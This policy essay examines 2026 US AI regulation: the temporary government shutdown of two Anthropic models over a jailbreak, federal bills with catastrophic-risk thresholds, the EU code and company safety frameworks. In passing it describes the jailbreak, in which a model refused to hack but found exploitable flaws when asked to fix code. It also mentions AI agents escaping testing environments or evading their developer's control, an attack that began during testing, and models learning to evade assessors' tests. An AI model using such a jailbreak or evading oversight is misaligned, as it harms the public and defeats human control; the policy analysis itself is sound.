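President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in early June. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the order asked for early access to AI models so that the government could oversee them. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further and was calling for mandatory tests of four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

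Two days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models went offline. The administration cited a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Amazon had told the government about it. Fable 5 refused to hack a server when told to, but it would look for weaknesses in a program if a user asked it to fix the code, and the user could then exploit them. Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 could return once the company had fixed the jailbreak.

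Mowshowitz argued that no company could fix it, because a model that repairs security flaws has to find them first, and that two models already on sale, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, easily found the same weaknesses. That is a good reason to think the demonstration added little danger. But a demonstration shows only the least that a jailbreak can unlock, and a stronger model might find flaws that older ones would miss. Mowshowitz also wrote within a week of the shutdown and openly criticized it. The two sides had no agreed way to settle the matter, because nobody had stated how much harm was too much or whether to count only the harm beyond what other models could already do.

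Access returned on 1 July. The government has since reviewed frontier models under a framework that it had still not released in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that are still unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. AI developers can't tell which worst-case calculation, if any, the reviewers perform. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, published a sample calculation in 1962 after applicants had reached very different conclusions about the worst accident.

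One official tied the release of models to the strengthening of the government's own defences. This is sensible, but developers can't control those defences. Without a published rule, nobody outside the government knows what would happen to a model already on sale if the defences fell behind.

The episode shows that an authority can stop a hosted model quickly, and a fixed procedure might have been too slow if the danger had been real. The need for speed is a good reason for an emergency power, but not for keeping secret the standard a model must meet to return to the market.

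In September the administration also signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. According to AP, the accord mainly covers voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, but auditors can check little unless someone specifies what a safe model is.

### The bills before Congress

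*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The main benefit would be that a company could read the law it must follow.

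The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies more on disclosure and outside assessment. Trahan has since revised it so that states can keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

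Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress, and Amodei published further proposals on 30 November. The table compares the more detailed plans on the three questions that matter for a bounding rule.

| Proposal | Worst case | Bound | What repeats the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | For emergency orders, a "serious and immediate danger" | Government safety standards, and possible limits on growth in capabilities or inputs | Each internal or external deployment |
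| FRONTIER Act, original text | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Risk thresholds that the developer chooses | A new or substantially modified model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same numbers, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control | None fixed in advance, since a judge decides | Regular outside reviews |
| Amodei's November proposals | Biological, cyber and national security threats, and loss of control | Safety thresholds, and a wait before a new model helps build the next | Each training run and each internal use |

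The SAFE draft is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the speed of progress. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities or "inputs to the development of frontier models" may grow. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

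A limit on measured capability would suit a licence for later updates better than a limit on training computation, because GPT-5 outperformed a model trained with more computation.

The draft's biggest problem is delay. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and if the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, and Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a targeted power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. So for the first 18 months, the Act would mostly let the government stop a model after someone had noticed a danger.

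The bills also differ over who does the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE relies on government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal plan proposed by OpenAI, points out that private assessors would have to build their industry from nothing. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent. But a requirement to test every model before release works only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. MONITOR and SAFE would face the same shortage of skilled testers.

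### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a disaster of a given size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. It must also happen in one of a few ways:

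- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people is a low threshold compared with the examples in the safety-case literature, which start at around 1,000 deaths. But those examples include a probability, such as one in ten million a year, while the bill uses only the word "material". A one in 100 chance of killing 60 people is surely material. It is unclear from the definition whether a one in a million chance is too, and the answer could decide whether a model passes.

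The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many smaller incidents. Suppose that one request in 5,000 to the invented coding agent did $10,000 of damage. At a billion requests a year, the agent would cause $2 billion of damage annually, but no incident would come anywhere near the threshold. The definitions also don't cover the case where 1,000 copies of the agent make the same mistake on the same day, so the developer and the government could argue over whether that was one incident or 1,000. An authority worried about copies failing together would want the law to count those failures as one incident.

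Some serious attacks would also fall below the bill's dollar threshold. In the earlier scenario, criminals used the coding agent while its misuse filter was down, and the attack cost $300 million. That was three times what the imagined authority would tolerate but less than a third of the bill's threshold. The bill also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

One defense of a high threshold is that it keeps the law narrow. Lawsuits and ordinary criminal law can deal with a $300 million fraud, and early advocates of licensing wanted it only for the gravest risks. This defense works for one-off harms that a company can pay for. It is less convincing for the agent's $2 billion of small harms, because each victim may lose too little to sue.

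Under the bill, a developer isn't responsible for dangerous information if people can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Companies therefore can't excuse an answer by pointing to a competitor's AI that gives the same one. This closes much, but perhaps not all, of the loophole that appears when regulators count only the harm a model adds to what exists. The clause on weapons covers only help that is not publicly available, and it has no matching exception for help from other models. A developer could argue that any help an open-weight model gives its users is publicly available.

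Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. This test sets no fixed limit on harm. It is close to Harsanyi's method, under which the coding agent was acceptable if its catastrophe had a probability below 1%. By that method, an agent with ten times the benefits would be acceptable even if the probability were nearly 10%.

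Weighing benefits against risks keeps a regulator from refusing a very useful system because of a remote danger. But the developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while a hospital that never bought the agent might bear much of the loss. Benefits are also far easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer could present a precise figure for the benefits and an optimistic guess for the probability. A law could keep the comparison and also set a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies however large the benefits are.

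### "Foreseeable" and "imminent"

Requiring a risk to be foreseeable works like the evidence test that the US adopted for environmental reviews in 1986. It excludes pure speculation, but it also excludes an unexpected jump in capability until someone demonstrates the new ability, which is too late for an open-weight model that has already been released.

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly independent audits of large developers, which would partly counter the incentive not to look for new dangers. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need assessments by a licensed verification organisation.

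Anthropic's draft uses a stricter test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the same thresholds. Only the Commerce Department could block or suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators who found an "imminent" risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

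Anthropic's draft would reverse the burden of proof in a safety case, so that a model stays on the market unless the government proves a near-term danger. The company has an obvious interest in this because it lost two models to a government order in June. But that order also shows why a court might be useful. A judge could have asked officials how a request to fix code created a risk of more than $1 billion when older models found the same flaws.

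Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale or widespread deaths. The draft's power could still be used, because the test concerns risk rather than past harm. But a judge would have no comparable disaster to reason from and would be relying on the same uncertain estimates as everyone else.

A danger can also be grave without being near, like a biological weapon that takes years to build. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so it could miss such a danger too. Imminence is a reasonable requirement for shutting down a product that people already depend on, but a poor one for blocking a release, particularly of open weights, which nobody can withdraw.

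The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the original FRONTIER Act unusually promising and points to its power to suspend a model's development or deployment. Power over development matters because some of the worst incidents have begun before release. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its definitions might therefore have excluded the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

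Senator Maria Cantwell's framework avoids this gap. Under it, the government would write standards for catastrophic risks, including agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### What would reopen a decision

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a new report on a model's capabilities and risks when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that requires a new risk assessment. This covers many changes the developer makes, but no new report is due if someone else publishes a much better harness or hospitals stop installing updates, because neither counts as a modification of the model.

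Other parts of the bill deal with some of these changes. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models to the government, including risks from internal use, and review their safety frameworks every year. A verification organisation would lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This last provision is unusual, and it is valuable because assessors might otherwise keep using a test that the best models have learned to pass or evade.

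The Act applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Every two years the regulator must consider whether to raise this threshold, taking into account advances in efficiency, but the Act gives the regulator no power to lower it. As training gets more efficient, equally dangerous models will need fewer operations and fall outside the law. The power to raise the threshold protects small companies from pointless paperwork, which is a fair aim, but the regulator also needs the power to lower it.

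Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing both AI companies and their systems. Her National AI Charter Act, published as a framework but not yet as a bill, would require every AI company to get a federal charter and seek reapproval every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, so the framework doesn't rely on the charter for safety analyses, which are needed far more often than every 10 years.

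### A waiting period or a ceiling

Amodei's November proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. He wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, and a qualified agency could extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that collects hostile reactions to the plan, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exception for safety research.

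A waiting period sets a bound that doesn't depend on measuring capability. If a model could design and train its successor in a single day, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about 24. A large jump in capability could still happen within one generation, because the wait limits only the number of generations. The exception for safety research could also weaken the limit, since some work on making models reliable makes them more capable too.

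UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, besides the wait, Amodei would require developers to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and to accept testing by the government or licensed organisations. Independent assessors would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These rules would cover the period between the end of training and the first thorough test, when a deployment licence offers the least protection.

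The plan has critics on both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that it depends entirely on the regulator. He argues that nobody would supervise the officials who could switch AI off, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Court review, as in Anthropic's draft bill, would partly address the worry about officials. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes AI can be built safely.

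The Sanders bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have instead suggested limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limit as safety techniques improve.

Both ideas come close to directly limiting $c_{\max}$, and both depend on measuring it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have long exceeded people at some specialised tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. The best models already complete some of the hardest tests available, which makes an exact ceiling difficult to enforce. Another weakness of an adjustable limit is that a company seeking a higher one will supply much of the evidence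 that its safety techniques have improved.

### The European code and the American state laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It isn't a licensing system, because developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model but don't need permission to release it.

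The code's method is closer to a bounding rule than that of any of the American bills. Developers must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could cause harm. They must leave a safety margin for capabilities that tests missed, capabilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that people get around. When they test a model, they must elicit its capabilities as well as realistic misusers could.

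The code also requires a developer to update its report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reason can be new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, or better testing methods. A harness built by a third party would therefore require an update if it weakened the developer's case, as it would under a dynamic safety case.

But the code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to each developer. Two companies could follow the code carefully and still accept very different chances of the same disaster. The best argument for this approach is that regulators don't yet know enough to set a limit themselves, and that developers' written criteria at least let the AI Office compare companies and question the most lenient. This is a reasonable start, but someone who doesn't profit from the release still needs to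 set the limit.

Tam's *United States* summarises the main disclosure and auditing duties that American states have adopted, again without licences. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion, and the federal bills later borrowed much of its wording.

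*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on rules under which developers write and publish safety frameworks. Publication puts some pressure on companies, because outsiders can see the limit a company chose and complain if the company exceeds it. But no official can refuse a model because the limit was too generous. In September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that voluntary transparency is not enough without binding standards, and urged the Senate to have the government set them. The SAFE and MONITOR bills suggest that some legislators have since moved towards that view.

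### What companies require of themselves

Company policies contain the most detailed capability limits for AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards, and the company's testers look for early signs that a model is approaching one. Both frameworks and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tie stronger safeguards to greater danger, so reaching a limit usually leads to more safeguards rather than a refusal to deploy the model.

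These policies handle jumps in capability better than a yearly licence would, because a company can test each new version and knows about it before anyone else. Their weakness is that the same company sets the limit, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the limit, and can later change the policy.

In November, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

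By delaying for six weeks, Anthropic has come close to refusing itself a licence, and the delay sets it back against its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic alone will judge in January whether its progress is good enough. Smaller research runs have also continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

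In September, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. This would require a decision earlier than a deployment licence does, and would cover theft and misbehaviour during training. Developers would have to assess a model that doesn't exist yet, so their worst-case bound would be a forecast unless training stopped at set points for tests. The safety case's value would also depend on who could reject it.

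Another problem with voluntary limits is that competitors don't have to follow them. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, and one of its employees said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Critics of Amodei's plan cite this as evidence that Google isn't slowing down, though quick releases don't show that it tested the models badly. Google's pace shows why Amodei now wants the limits in law. If one company waits six weeks and its rivals don't, the public may face much the same danger from a different model.
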